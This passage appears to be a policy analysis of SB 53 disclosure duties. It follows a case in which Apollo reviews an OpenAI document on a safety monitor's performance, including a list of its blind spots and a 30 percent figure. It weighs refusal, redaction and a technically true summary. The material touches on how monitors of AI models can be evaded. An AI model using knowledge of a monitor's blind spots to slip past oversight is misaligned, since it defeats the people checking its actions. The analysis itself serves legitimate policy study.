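If the document is within the scope, OpenAI can refuse to share it as a security risk. The list of blind spots is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't justify withholding the other pages, and Apollo could ask for a copy without the list. If OpenAI still refused, Apollo could report that it could not assess the question. Readers would then know what was missing from the assessment, but they might not know which ground OpenAI had relied on for refusing.

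OpenAI might instead show Apollo the whole document and later ask it to cut the 30 percent figure from its report. Apollo would then be in a much stronger position, because it would know that nobody could learn how to evade the monitor from the figure alone. OpenAI can't demand the cut simply because the figure is unfavourable, but it could truthfully call the figure confidential. Apollo could reply by writing that a redaction had removed important evidence about how well the monitor works, and many readers would guess that the evidence was unfavourable.

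SB 53 requires OpenAI to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, but not to publish the document itself. The monitor's test might be part of one of those assessments. If OpenAI published the page with the figure blacked out and a note saying it had removed a performance measure to protect public safety, it would have to keep the original for five years. An attorney general who obtained the original would see that the hidden figure was only a percentage and could ask how hiding it had protected anyone.

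But OpenAI could write in its summary that the monitor caught most of the staged attempts. That would be true and involve no redaction, so the duties to justify the omission and keep the original would not apply. If Apollo had read the document, it would notice what the summary left out, but OpenAI could still ask Apollo to leave the figure out of Apollo's own report.
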